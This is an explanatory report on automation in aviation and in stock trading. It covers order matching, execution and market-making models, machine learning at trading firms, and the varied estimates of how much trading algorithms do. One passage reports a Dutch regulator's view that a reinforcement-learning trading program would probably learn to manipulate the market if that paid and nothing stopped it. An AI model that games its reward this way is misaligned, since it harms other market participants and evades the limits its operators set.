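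The landing shows that a certified system can respond to an emergency at altitude, choose where to land and bring a small aircraft to a stop on the runway, but not that it is reliable enough for airliners. Garmin told The Air Current that regulators had accepted lower reliability than for airliner autoland because a flight whose pilots are incapacitated is likely to end badly without the system.

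An automatic landing system can be excellent as a last resort but far too dangerous for routine use. To use invented numbers, suppose the system fails on one landing in 1,000, and one flight in a million needs it because the pilot is incapacitated. Those failures would cause one crash in a billion flights. If an airline used the same system for every landing, one flight in 1,000 would crash.

One success is also little evidence of how often the system would fail. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026). They included piston aircraft and twin-engine jets, but the system still had only one recorded activation in a real emergency, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026).

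### Flights without a pilot on board

No scheduled passenger or cargo service appears to fly large aircraft without pilots on board in 2026. The evidence is clearest for Europe, where the two-pilot rule forbids pilotless airliners. EASA's 2026 plan lists completely autonomous cargo aircraft among emerging business models that will challenge how authorities regulate aviation.

Reliable Robotics, a US company, is developing an autopilot that would stay on from taxi to landing, starting with an aircraft smaller than an airliner, the single-engine Cessna Caravan. A pilot on board would supervise it at first, and the company plans to move that pilot to the ground later. The autopilot is meant for normal use, so it has to meet stricter reliability standards than Garmin's emergency system. A company executive told The Air Current that the remote pilot would still be responsible for the flight.

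Small drones already have their own EU operating rules, but the infrastructure for flying many of them together is incomplete. The EU has rules for U-space, a set of services for managing drone traffic in designated airspace. In its 2026 plan, EASA says that it does not expect most member states to finish introducing U-space in the short term, and that even the more advanced countries still want its help.

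## How trading algorithms turn decisions into orders

Airliners still carry two pilots, but shares trade all day with no person present at the moment of the trade. Electronic trading has mostly replaced the trading floors where people called out prices to each other, according to *Algorithmic and High-frequency Trading in Hong Kong’s Equity Market* (2021), a report by Hong Kong's monetary research institute, HKIMR. A share purchase now usually passes through several programs, each automating a different part of the work.

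### Order books and matching

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the orders to buy and sell that have not yet traded. These are limit orders, which Rao (2022) describes in a Stanford lecture as a price and a size. The price is the worst one the sender will accept. Suppose the book for one company looks like this:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
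| $50.12 | | 500 |
| $50.11 | | 400 |
| $50.10 | | 300 |
| $50.08 | 600 | |
| $50.07 | 800 | |

The highest price any buyer will pay, the bid, is $50.08, and the lowest price any seller will take, the offer, is $50.10. Nothing trades while there is a gap between them. The gap is called the spread, and its midpoint, here $50.09, is the mid-price.

Now someone sends an order to buy 500 shares at up to $50.11. The exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs orders, fills the order with the 300 shares at $50.10 and then 200 of the 400 at $50.11, for an average of $50.104. If several sellers are waiting at $50.11, the engine usually starts with the one whose order arrived first. That leaves $50.11 as the lowest offer, so the purchase has raised the price for the next buyer. Traders call this price impact, and large investors use algorithms mainly to limit it.

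The buyer and the sellers in this example could all be people who typed in their orders. The exchange's computer would still match their orders, so we can't tell from automatic matching whether a person or a program decided to trade. Many exchanges also hold auctions at the start and end of the day, in which a computer finds the price at which the most shares can trade.

### A fund's order for 100,000 shares

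Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 100,000 shares of this company. Sending the whole order at once would use up every offer in the book and push the price up sharply. A trader at the fund therefore picks an execution algorithm to split up the order and sets limits, such as finishing by the close, paying no more than $50.60 a share and making up no more than 10 per cent of trading at any time.

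One common choice aims for the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the total money that changed hands in a share during the day divided by the number of shares traded. To match it, the algorithm buys in proportion to the market's trading. Suppose the company's shares usually trade 2 million times a day, and past data show how that volume spreads over the session:

| Time | Expected share of volume | Shares to buy | Average market price |
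|---|---|---|---|
| 9.30 to 10.30 | 25% | 25,000 | $50.00 |
| 10.30 to 12.30 | 20% | 20,000 | $50.20 |
| 12.30 to 14.30 | 18% | 18,000 | $50.10 |
| 14.30 to 16.00 | 37% | 37,000 | $50.40 |

The fund then accounts for 5 per cent of the volume all day. If it bought at an even pace instead, it would account for about 3 per cent of the volume in the first hour and 8.5 per cent in the early afternoon, when fewer sellers are trading and its orders would move the price more.

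If the fund pays the market's average price in each period, its own average is $50.206. That is also the market's VWAP if trading volume matches the forecast. If more of the day's trading happens after 14.30 than forecast, the VWAP will be higher, because the price is highest then, and the fund will beat its target by luck.

Within each period, the algorithm splits the purchase again, perhaps into a hundred orders of 250 shares in the first hour, and chooses a price for each order. An order to buy at $50.08 saves two cents a share compared with paying the offer of $50.10, but it joins the queue behind orders for 600 other shares and may never trade. The algorithm can wait if it is on schedule, but pays the offer if it has fallen behind.

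A router then chooses where to send the order, because the same share trades on several exchanges and private venues. Suppose the algorithm has to buy 600 shares at once. The router might first try a dark pool, a venue that does not display its orders, and get 100 shares there at the mid-price. If two exchanges have 300 and 200 shares on offer at $50.10, it times an order to each so that both arrive at almost the same moment. Otherwise, sellers on the second exchange could see the trade on the first and raise their prices.

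In a 2025 survey of hedge funds by the trade magazine The TRADE, 74 per cent of respondents used VWAP algorithms, more than any other type, according to Cocksedge in *Beyond the Data*. Algorithms that search for dark liquidity came next at 68 per cent, followed by those that keep to a fixed percentage of the market's volume at 67 per cent. These figures show how many respondents used each type, but not how many shares they traded with it.

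### The trade-off between price impact and risk

A fund can match the VWAP and still get a poor result. If the share price climbs from $50 to $52 during the day, the fund will pay about $51 for a share that cost $50 when the manager decided to buy. Implementation shortfall algorithms are designed to limit this cost, measured from the price at the time of the decision. They accounted for 20 per cent of the volume traded through algorithms in 2020, according to Coalition Greenwich (2021), a research firm that surveys US investors.

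Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, gave the best-known mathematical treatment of the problem. They describe a sale, but a purchase works the same way. A trader who sells quickly pushes the price down, while one who sells slowly holds the shares for longer and risks a fall in the market. The model picks the schedule that minimises

E + λV

where E is the expected cost of trading in dollars, V is the variance of that cost and λ is the trader's aversion to risk. If the trader sells once a day for N days, and the cost terms are grouped together, then

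E = F + c(n₁² + n₂² + … + n_N²)

V = σ²(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)

n₁ is the number of shares sold on the first day and x₁ the number still unsold after it, and so on for the later days. The volatility σ is the typical daily price change in dollars, F is the cost that no schedule can avoid, and c measures the extra cost of selling fast. The n terms are squared because selling twice as many shares in a day lowers the price by twice as much, and the lower price applies to twice as many shares.

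In the paper's example, a trader has five days to sell 1,000,000 shares priced at $50. Its assumptions make σ $0.95, F $187,500, c 0.000002375 and λ 0.000001. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives:

| Schedule | Shares sold each day | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost | E + λV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on day 1 | 1,000,000 | $2.56 million | $0 | 2.56 million |
| Equal amounts | 200,000 | $0.66 million | $1.04 million | 1.75 million |
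| Best schedule for this λ | 458,000, then 252,000, 142,000, 86,000 and 62,000 | $0.91 million | $0.60 million | 1.28 million |

The best schedule costs about $250,000 more on average than selling equal amounts, but it makes the result much less uncertain. Its general form is

shares left at time t = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) ÷ sinh(κT)

where X is the number of shares at the start, T is the time allowed, and sinh(z) is (e^z − e^−z)/2. The speed κ is roughly √(λσ²/c), or 0.6 a day in the example. A more volatile share or a more nervous trader raises κ and brings the selling forward. A share that is harder to sell without moving the price has a higher c, which spreads the sales more evenly.

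Someone has to choose λ before the computer can solve for the schedule. With λ at zero, the equal schedule is best. Two traders with the same shares and software can get different schedules without either making a mistake, because they can choose different values of λ.

The model also assumes that past price changes don't help predict the next one, so the program can work out the whole schedule before trading starts and doesn't need to change it when the price moves. Almgren and Chriss tested this assumption and found that reacting to short-term price patterns would gain little on a large order. For a scheduled event, such as a company's results, they recommend one plan until the announcement and then another that depends on the outcome. Unexpected news can make any schedule wrong, so a trader has reason to keep watching.

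A less well-supported assumption is that price impact grows in proportion to trading speed. *Market impact models and optimal execution algorithms*, an Imperial College lecture, reports that the price change over a large order follows a square-root law, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far, instead of four times. The general trade-off still holds, but the exact schedule in the table would change.

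### How a market maker sets its prices

An execution algorithm stops when it has finished a fixed job, while a market maker's program keeps offering both to buy and to sell. It estimates a fair value for the share, places a bid below that value and an offer above it, checks what has traded and adjusts both prices. According to London Business School, most market makers now automate how they manage their inventory, the shares they hold as a result of trading.

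Inventory is the main risk in the model that Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, developed. A market maker who has bought more shares than it has sold will lose money if the price falls. The model therefore replaces the mid-price with a reservation price, which is what the share is worth to this market maker given what it already holds:

r = s − qγσ²(T − t)

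Here r is the reservation price, s is the mid-price, q is the number of shares held, γ is the market maker's aversion to risk, σ is the volatility and T − t is the time left until the end of trading. If the market maker has sold shares it doesn't own, q is negative and r is above the mid-price. It then places its bid and offer at equal distances from r, with a total spread of

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k)

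where k measures how quickly the chance of a trade falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price.

In this example, s = $100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1 and k = 1.5, and the whole trading period, of length 1, remains. A market maker with no shares has a reservation price of $100 and a spread of $1.69, so it bids $99.15 and offers at $100.85. After it buys two shares, its reservation price falls to $99.20, and it bids $98.35 and offers at $100.05. A sale and a purchase were equally likely before, but a sale is now about 11 times as likely as a purchase, so the inventory tends to shrink. The quotes are unrealistically far apart for a large company's shares, but real programs can shift their prices in the same way.

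In 1,000 simulations, Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this strategy with one that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. Adjusting for inventory lowered the average profit from 68.4 to 65.0 but cut the standard deviation of profit from 12.7 to 6.6. The simulated market followed the model's own assumptions, including that nobody knows more than the market maker about where the price is going.

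Market makers worry a great deal about traders who react to news faster than they do. Suppose bad news lowers a share's fair value from $50.09 to $50.05 while a market maker's program is still bidding $50.08 for 300 shares. A faster trader can sell it those shares for 3 cents more than they are worth, costing the market maker $9. To avoid this, the program cancels its bid and places a new one whenever its estimate of fair value changes.

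A program can also move its prices in advance, based on forecasts of the share's fundamental price. Capponi, Figueroa-López and Yu (2021) built such forecasts into a market-making model and found that a market maker has less reason to adjust for inventory if it is unsure how strongly trading will respond to its quotes.

### Arbitrage between venues

When the same share trades on several exchanges, its prices can briefly differ. If someone on exchange A is offering 300 shares at $50.10 while a buyer on exchange B is bidding $50.12 for as many, an arbitrage program can buy on A and sell on B, making $6 before fees. These trades remove the low offer and the high bid, which brings the two prices closer together.

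The risk is that only one of the two trades goes through. If the buyer on B cancels after the program has bought on A, the firm owns 300 shares it did not want. If it sells them at $50.08, it loses $6. Firms reduce this risk by putting their computers in the same data centre as the exchange's computers, a service called co-location. High-frequency trading firms often make only a fraction of a cent per trade, according to HKIMR, so they need to make a huge number of trades.

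### What happens to a retail order

An investor who taps "buy" on a phone usually trades without an execution algorithm, because an order for, say, 20 shares has almost no price impact. The investor's broker sends the order to an exchange, an alternative trading system or an off-exchange market maker, according to a report on market conditions in early 2021 by staff at the SEC, the US markets regulator.

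Such a market maker, also called a wholesale dealer, fills many retail orders from its own holdings, normally at the best public price or slightly better. If the public bid and offer are $50.08 and $50.10, its program might sell the 20 shares at $50.098. The investor saves four cents in total compared with the public offer, and the dealer earns 16 cents compared with the mid-price. The dealer may pay the broker for sending the order. Wholesale dealers want these orders because small investors rarely know something that is about to move the price, so selling to them is safer than selling to an anonymous trader on an exchange.

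The table shows how people and programs typically divide the work in these kinds of trading.

| Type of trading | Setting the goal | Choosing the plan | Carrying it out | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large order through an execution algorithm | Fund manager, or the fund's own model | Trader picks the algorithm and limits; programs choose sizes, times and venues | Programs | Program tracks its schedule; trader watches the whole order |
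| Market making | Staff set the profit target and risk limits | Program sets prices and sizes | Program | Program tracks its inventory; staff watch total holdings and losses |
| Arbitrage | Staff choose the markets and risk limits | Program finds price gaps and chooses sizes | Program | Program checks both trades; staff watch total holdings and losses |
| Retail order through a wholesale dealer | Investor | Broker's router chooses the dealer; dealer's program sets the price | Programs | Mostly programs; staff review the prices later |

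### When a program decides what to buy

The first row of the table covers two very different funds. At one, a manager spends three months studying a company and decides to buy 100,000 shares. At the other, a program ranks 3,000 companies every night and orders the shares it predicts will do best. Both funds may then use the same VWAP algorithm, and their orders would look much the same to the exchange.

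The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, distinguishes execution algorithms from trading algorithms in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. Trading algorithms make the investment decision themselves and then carry it out. Market-making and arbitrage programs are usually trading algorithms in this sense.

People at the second fund still choose the data, write or train the model, and limit how much it can buy of any one company, and they can switch it off. But nobody has to form an opinion about a company before the fund buys its shares. The first fund's execution algorithm can buy at a bad time or pay too much, but it doesn't choose which companies to invest in.

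### Where trading firms use machine learning

In 2022, the AFM surveyed and interviewed four major firms about the kinds of machine learning in their trading algorithms. The firms trade at high frequency with their own money, mostly as market makers or arbitrageurs. Between 80 and 100 per cent of their algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. The AFM warned that the findings did not represent high-frequency trading in general.

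The learned models mostly predicted prices. Firms trained them on past data, using methods that ranged from simple regression to neural networks. The models used hundreds or thousands of inputs. Most inputs, such as recent price changes and the balance between buy and sell orders, came from the order book. None of the models relied on a company's profits or prospects.

A small version of such a model could use the order book from the start of this section. After the purchase of 500 shares, buyers want 600 shares at the best bid and sellers offer 200 at the best price. One measure of imbalance is

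(600 − 200) ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.5

Suppose training on past data has produced this formula, a form of logistic regression:

probability that the price rises = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.2 × imbalance))

The model gives a probability of 65 per cent. A programmer has separately written a rule to buy whenever the probability is above 60 per cent, so the program buys. The AFM found that the firms it studied also had people choose how the program responds to the model's output. The programmed actions were limited to sending, changing and cancelling orders.

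This division can make surveys misleading. The AFM noticed that a firm might deny using machine learning in its trading, but say yes when asked whether its algorithms used a learned model's output to set a price. Global Trading, summarising another report, says that most algorithmic trading at banks and large market makers still uses fairly transparent rules, though many big proprietary firms are adding machine learning. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from programs that combine fixed rules with learned predictions.

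Other traders can also mislead the model because it relies on the order book. If someone adds a fake order to sell 1,000 shares at $50.11, the imbalance in the example falls to −0.33 and the predicted chance of a rise falls to 40 per cent. The program no longer buys, although nothing about the company has changed. Placing orders with the intention of cancelling them is called spoofing, and it is illegal in many markets. If a model has hundreds of overlapping inputs, the firm may take longer to notice the manipulation.

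Most of the firms were not very concerned about being unable to explain their models, and argued that supervisors should judge an algorithm by its orders. The AFM replied that if an algorithm seems to disrupt the market, the firm has to be able to explain whether the algorithm's behaviour was legitimate. An algorithm's past orders may also not be enough to predict what it will do after the next update to its model.

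None of the four firms used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most, without anyone writing a rule such as "buy above 60 per cent". The AFM thought such a program would probably learn to manipulate the market if doing so was profitable and nothing prevented it.

Some brokers, pension funds and hedge funds have developed machine-learning models that split large orders across times and venues, according to Global Trading. *Summary and key findings from ESMA’s TRV on AI in EU Securities*, a second-hand account of a European regulator's report, adds that firms use reinforcement learning to choose the size and timing of the smaller orders, but it doesn't give the number of firms. An execution program has less freedom than a trading algorithm because it can't change which shares to buy or how many.

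There is less evidence that machine learning is used to choose execution algorithms. A shortage of data may be one reason. Eric Brown, a currency trader at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, said in February 2026 that a handful of algorithmic trades a week was too small a sample for significant conclusions, according to Cocksedge. A high-frequency firm, by contrast, can collect new examples for a price model all day.

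The most detailed recent survey is the AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), which 323 firms answered in the first half of 2025. Of the 36 proprietary traders, 26 used artificial intelligence or planned to within a year. Among those 26, 65 per cent reported using it to tune the settings of trading algorithms, 62 per cent to improve trading strategies and 62 per cent to forecast prices. Across all types of firm, 13 said they used reinforcement learning, but the AFM does not report how many used it to trade.

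Firms mostly use language models for work other than turning decisions into orders. Of the 170 firms in the survey that used artificial intelligence or planned to, 80 per cent used tools that process language, and the most common uses included gathering information and analysing data.

Fewer firms planned to use AI agents, which can act for a user with little or no human intervention. In the same survey, 78 per cent of the 323 firms had no plan to introduce them within 12 months. Plans may have changed since early 2025, and the question covered agents for any purpose, so the other 22 per cent were not necessarily planning to let them trade. In April 2026, AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* called for clear rules on accountability before trading agents come into wider use. It did not report how many firms already used them to place orders.

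## How much stock trading is done by algorithms

Published figures for the machine share of stock trading range from 24 to 90 per cent. Some cover all algorithmic trading, while others cover only high-frequency trading (HFT), which uses very fast connections and sends very many messages. The figures are also percentages of different totals, and many are estimates by consultants who couldn't see who had sent each order. The better evidence suggests that HFT alone made up roughly half of US share trading in the mid-2010s and about 60 per cent on European venues in 2018 and 2019. The share for all algorithmic trading was higher in both cases, because it includes slower algorithms.

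### Legal definitions

Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if any one feature of an order is automated with limited or no human intervention. Examples include whether to send the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. A supplementary regulation, which ESMA quotes, treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing the order.

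The fund's purchase of 100,000 shares in the previous section therefore counts as algorithmic trading, even though a person chose the company, the amount and the highest price. If a trader had typed in an order for 250 shares at $50.08 and a computer had only picked the exchange, the trade would not count, because the law excludes systems that only route orders. It also excludes systems that only confirm trades or process them afterwards. So an algorithmic share of 80 per cent would not mean that computers had chosen 80 per cent of the investments.

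High-frequency trading (HFT) is a subset of algorithmic trading, and the EU definition has three conditions. The firm must use infrastructure that reduces delays, such as computers in or near the exchange's data centre. Its system must initiate, generate, route or execute individual orders without human intervention. The firm must also send an average of at least two messages (orders, quotes or cancellations) a second in one financial instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. Only messages about instruments with a liquid market count. Two messages a second adds up to 61,200 over a trading day of eight and a half hours.

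US law did not define high-frequency trading (HFT) in June 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a briefing for the US Congress. In 2010 the SEC had listed typical features, including trading with the firm's own money, holding shares for very short periods, cancelling many orders and ending the day with few holdings. The EU definition requires none of these features, but it does require a high message rate, to which cancellations contribute. A bank's fast algorithm for executing a client's order could therefore be HFT under EU law but fall outside the SEC's description.

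### European shares in 2013

*High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for ESMA, measured HFT in two ways using the same data. The data covered every message and trade in 100 stocks from nine EU countries on 12 trading venues in May 2013, about 456 million messages and 10.5 million trades.

One method classified firms by their main business. The researchers used company websites, news articles, industry events and some discussions with supervisors to identify 20 of the 394 groups of firms as high-frequency traders, then counted all trading by those groups as high-frequency trading (HFT). The other method classified trading by speed. If the fastest 10 per cent of a firm's order changes and cancellations in a share came within 100 milliseconds, all its trading in that share counted as HFT.

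| Measure | HFT share, classified by firm | HFT share, classified by order speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Most of the gap between the columns comes from investment banks, which did 61 per cent of the trading by value. None of that trading counted as HFT when the researchers classified by firm, because HFT was not the banks' main business. When they classified by speed, about a third of it did. But if a bank runs a fast market-making program and also trades slowly for clients in the same share, the speed method counts both as HFT. Bouveret and colleagues therefore treated the left column as a lower bound and the right column as a likely upper bound.

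The bounds are approximate. The speed method gives 37 per cent of value if the limit is 50 milliseconds instead of 100, and 60 per cent if it is 500. On the Milan exchange, the speed method was meant to give the upper bound but gave 20 per cent of value, less than the 25 per cent found by firm. Some HFT firms there presumably didn't cancel or change enough orders quickly to be counted by the speed method.

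The table also shows that HFT firms sent about three times as many orders per trade as other traders, and that their average trade was about a quarter smaller. This is why their share is highest when measured by number of orders and lowest when measured by value traded.

HFT firms' share of trading by value also varied between venues. It was 8 per cent on the Irish Stock Exchange and 40 per cent on BATS and Chi-X, two newer venues. In Madrid it was zero because no HFT firm was a direct member of the exchange, although the speed method classified 32 per cent of trading there as HFT. HFT was also more common in the shares of larger companies, so a sample of only the largest companies would have given a higher figure.

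Germany's law on HFT came into force halfway through the month. Afterwards, the share of value traded by HFT firms on Deutsche Börse fell from 23 to 19 per cent, while the share classified as HFT by speed rose from 34 to 36 per cent. Two weeks are too short to judge the law's effect, but the choice of method can affect the apparent trend as well as the level.

### European trading venues in 2018 and 2019

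ESMA later collected quarterly totals from 52 trading venues in 24 countries. The totals are divided into HFT, other algorithmic trading and non-algorithmic trading, so they cover more than the 2013 study. In 2018 and 2019, HFT made up around 60 per cent of share trading by volume, and the split between the three categories was fairly stable.

The remaining 40 per cent or so includes slower algorithms as well as trading without algorithms. ESMA charts the split but doesn't state it as a percentage in the text. Algorithms therefore did at least about 60 per cent of this trading.

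Estimates of HFT's share rose from between 24 and 43 per cent in 2013 to 60 per cent in 2018, but this may not reflect real growth. ESMA's later figures cover many more stocks and venues and use an EU definition of HFT that did not yet apply in 2013. The earlier study also gives 60 per cent with a speed threshold of 500 milliseconds.

According to ESMA, HFT accounted for about 50 to 70 per cent of the volume quoted in share orders, close to its share of trading. In the 2013 study, HFT firms' share of orders was almost twice their share of trades. One likely reason for the difference is that that study counted every order equally, while quoted volume gives more weight to large orders.

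Bond trading, by contrast, was almost entirely non-algorithmic until about the middle of 2019, but in the third quarter algorithms other than HFT did around 80 per cent of it. Such a jump within two quarters may reflect a change at a few large platforms or in how they classified trades, as well as a real change in how people traded bonds. HFT remained marginal in bonds, and ESMA thought this might be because bonds are less liquid. In derivatives, about 70 per cent of trades were non-algorithmic in the last quarter of 2019.

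ESMA also counted the firms that had told regulators they traded by algorithm. They typically made up between 42 and 60 per cent of members on the largest venues, but fewer than 10 per cent on some regional exchanges. These percentages measure how common algorithmic trading is among firms, not how much of the trading it accounts for, because a member that trades a few shares a day counts as much as one that trades millions.

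### Estimates for the United States

In the *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), SEC staff called the use of algorithms "pervasive in today's markets" (quoted in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*). "Pervasive" could mean 60 per cent of trading or 95 per cent. Congress had required the staff to report on the risks and benefits of algorithmic trading, rather than its market share. The staff concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions but that some types might worsen periods of stress.

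Public market data don't show which account sent each order, so researchers can't use them to determine exactly how much trading algorithms do. Researchers can look for signs of high-frequency trading (HFT), such as many cancellations or very small trades, but the SEC staff warned that other computer-assisted trading can produce the same signs. For example, a pension fund's execution algorithm may also send small orders and cancel them often. The staff described HFT as "a large subset, but by no means all" of algorithmic and computer-assisted trading, according to the Congressional Research Service.

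Most US figures come from research firms. Rosenblatt Securities estimated that high-frequency trading (HFT) firms executed as much as two-thirds of US stock trades between 2008 and 2011, and that their share may then have fallen to about half. It estimated that their volume fell from about 3.25 billion shares a day in 2009 to 1.6 billion in 2012. If their share was two-thirds in 2009 and half in 2012, other traders' volume barely changed, and the fall in HFT accounts for nearly all of the fall in total trading.

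Another research firm, TABB Group, estimated that HFT made up 56 per cent of US share trading by value in 2010 and 38 per cent in Europe, according to Brattle (2011), an economic consultancy's newsletter. The newsletter also says that HFT firms accounted for over 70 per cent of volume on US exchanges. The two US figures may be compatible because the first is a share of all trading and the second is a share of trading on exchanges. For example, if exchanges handled 80 per cent of all trading and HFT firms traded nowhere else, 70 per cent of exchange trading would be 56 per cent of the total.

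Exchanges are better placed to count high-frequency trades because they know which member sent each order. WatersTechnology's *Predatory Algorithms On the Prowl* reports that the London Stock Exchange linked 33 per cent of its order-book trades, and 32 per cent by value, to high-frequency trading in the first quarter of 2010. That is somewhat below TABB's 38 per cent for Europe, though London is only one market.

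By 2016, high-frequency trading (HFT) accounted for roughly 55 per cent of US share volume and about 40 per cent of European volume, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016). The highest figure, 90 per cent, doesn't conflict with these because it covers all algorithmic trading in the United States, and HFT is only part of that. Valerie Bogard, an analyst at TABB, gave the 90 per cent figure in an article published in the Taipei Times (2017), but added that there was "not a great way to quantify that". Her figure is an informed guess, but it is plausible because an order that an investor phones in to a sales desk may still reach the market through an algorithm.

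### The figure of 60 to 73 per cent

Articles about trading often say machines do 60 to 73 per cent of US stock trading. This range probably combines two estimates from 2009, both of which covered only high-frequency trading. In February, Aite Group's *New World Order* (2009) attributed more than 60 per cent of average daily US share volume to high-frequency traders. In July, Rob Iati of TABB Group put the figure at 73 per cent in a commentary that news organisations around the world reported. TABB then lowered its estimate to 70 per cent, according to Mondo Visione, but the higher number kept circulating.

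People soon confused the sources. Skinner (2010), in *More Banking Statistics*, objected that Wikipedia had credited Aite Group with a figure of 73 per cent. He cited lower figures of about 60 per cent from Reuters and 61 per cent from TABB, and pointed out that high-frequency trading and algorithmic trading are not the same thing. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, attributed a range of 60 to 70 per cent to "some estimates".

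More recent writers have changed what the range measures. Cocksedge uses 60 to 73 per cent as the figure for all algorithmic trading in US shares, and attributes it to estimates by JP Morgan and Bloomberg in a 2022 survey from the Bank for International Settlements. That survey series covers currencies and derivatives that trade outside exchanges, so it is an unlikely source for a figure about US shares.

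A web page titled *algorithmic and high frequency trading* attributes the same range to FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, and presents it as current. The page is not a reliable source for the figure, because it refers to an SEC report from April 2026 but names Gary Gensler as the agency's chairman, a post he left in January 2025. Algorithms may well do 60 to 73 per cent of US share trading today, or more, but an old estimate of HFT doesn't show that they do.

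### Counting both sides of a trade

Every trade has two sides, a buyer and a seller, so the claim that algorithms do 60 per cent of trading can mean more than one thing. In 100 trades of equal size, for example, algorithms might be on 120 of the 200 sides, or 60 per cent. The number of trades that involve an algorithm would then depend on how many of those 120 sides are paired with each other.

| How the sides pair up | Algorithms on both sides | Algorithm on one side | No algorithm | At least one algorithm |
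|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms trade only with each other | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Sides pair up at random | 36 | 48 | 16 | 84 |
| Every trade involves an algorithm | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

If the two sides of a trade are matched at random, the chance that both are algorithmic is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, and the chance that neither is algorithmic is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. At least one side is therefore algorithmic in 84 per cent of trades.

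More generally, if p is the share of sides that are algorithmic,

share with at least one algorithm + share with two = 2p

because adding the two shares counts each trade once for every algorithm in it. When p is 60 per cent, they must add up to 120 per cent. One can therefore describe the same market as 36 per cent or 84 per cent algorithmic without making an arithmetical mistake.

Traders don't pair up at random. Market makers' programs are always offering to trade, so an investor who types in an order is likely to trade with one. This would raise the share of trades with at least one algorithm above 84 per cent. Trades in large blocks of shares that two people arrange by telephone would lower it.

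The 2013 study appears to have counted sides, since its shares for HFT firms, investment banks and other firms add up to 100 per cent. If so, its figure of 24 per cent of value for HFT firms means they were on at least one side of between 24 and 48 per cent of trading. When market estimates don't state whether they count sides or trades, one could be almost twice as high as another for the same trading.

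### Trading outside the exchanges

Figures for exchanges also leave out the many US trades made off-exchange, either in dark pools or by dealers such as those that fill retail orders. Off-exchange trading was about half of US share volume in 2025. In February 2026, the three big exchange groups, ICE (which owns the New York Stock Exchange), Nasdaq and Cboe, handled 45.1 per cent of volume, according to SIFMA's *Equities and Options Monthly Metrics February 2026* (2026). Smaller exchanges and off-exchange trading made up the other 54.9 per cent. If the smaller exchanges had about 5 per cent, off-exchange trading was again about half of the total.

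The three groups handled more of the market by value (51.2 per cent) than by number of shares, because the average share traded on their exchanges was about 28 per cent more expensive than the average share traded elsewhere. An estimate based on exchange data therefore covers less of the market by number of shares than by dollar value.

If algorithms do 60 per cent of the trading on exchanges, and exchanges handle half of the market, the overall share could range from 30 per cent, if algorithms do none of the off-exchange trading, to 80 per cent, if they do all of it. The true range is narrower because dealers' programs fill many off-exchange orders and investors' algorithms send orders to dark pools.

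Retail trading shows why off-exchange volume is hard to classify. When an investor taps "buy" on a phone and a dealer's program fills the order, a person is on one side and a program is on the other. If all off-exchange trades were like this, algorithms would account for 50 per cent of the sides but take part in every trade. If algorithms also accounted for 70 per cent of the sides on exchanges, and those sides were paired at random, they would account for 60 per cent of sides across the whole market and take part in about 95 per cent of trades.

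ESMA's figures have a similar gap. They cover exchanges and other venues where many buyers and sellers meet, but leave out systematic internalisers, dealers that regularly fill clients' orders from their own holdings. In its review of the rules, ESMA saw some merit in extending the definition of algorithmic trading to these dealers. Most of the banks and brokers that responded strongly disagreed, mainly because they thought algorithms inside a dealer posed little risk to the rest of the market. The definition also affects the statistics, since a trade could be counted as algorithmic on an exchange but left out if the same programs completed it through a dealer.

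### Surveys of investors

Several widely quoted percentages come from surveys that ask investors how they send their own orders. In The TRADE's 2025 survey, about 63 per cent of hedge fund respondents said they used algorithms for more than half of their trading by value, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. Almost a third used them for more than 80 per cent of their trading, according to Cocksedge.

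Respondents gave their answers as ranges, so the average share of trading done by algorithms could be from about 41 to 75 per cent per respondent. The answers therefore don't show that algorithms do 63 per cent of hedge fund trading. Even the true average would give a small fund the same weight as a huge one, and it would leave out the market makers and arbitrage firms that do much of the trading.

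An older survey shows that figures for investors can differ greatly from those for the whole market. In July 2010, TABB Group interviewed 123 US asset managers and hedge funds and forecast that their use of algorithms would reach 35 per cent in 2011, according to Mondo Visione's *TABB Says Buy Side Use Of Algorithms Will Rise To 35%* (2010). Such firms accounted for nearly a third of US share volume, so if the 35 per cent is a share of their trading, their algorithmic trading made up about 12 per cent of all US trading. This figure is compatible with TABB's estimate of 56 per cent for HFT in 2010, because mostly different firms do the two kinds of trading. Adding them gives a rough total of 68 per cent for algorithmic trading at that time, though the figures are for different years and one measures value while the other measures shares.

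### The figures compared

The table lists the main figures and what each one counts. Only rows with the same measure and denominator are directly comparable, and their methods may still differ.

| Place | Year | Measure | Denominator | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2009 | HFT | Average daily share volume | Over 60% | Aite Group |
| United States | 2009 | HFT | Share volume | 73%, later revised to 70% | TABB, in Mondo Visione |
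| United States | 2010 | HFT | Value of all share trades | 56% | TABB, in Brattle |
| Europe | 2010 | HFT | Value of all share trades | 38% | TABB, in Brattle |
| London Stock Exchange | Early 2010 | Trades linked to HFT | Value of order-book trades | 32% | WatersTechnology |
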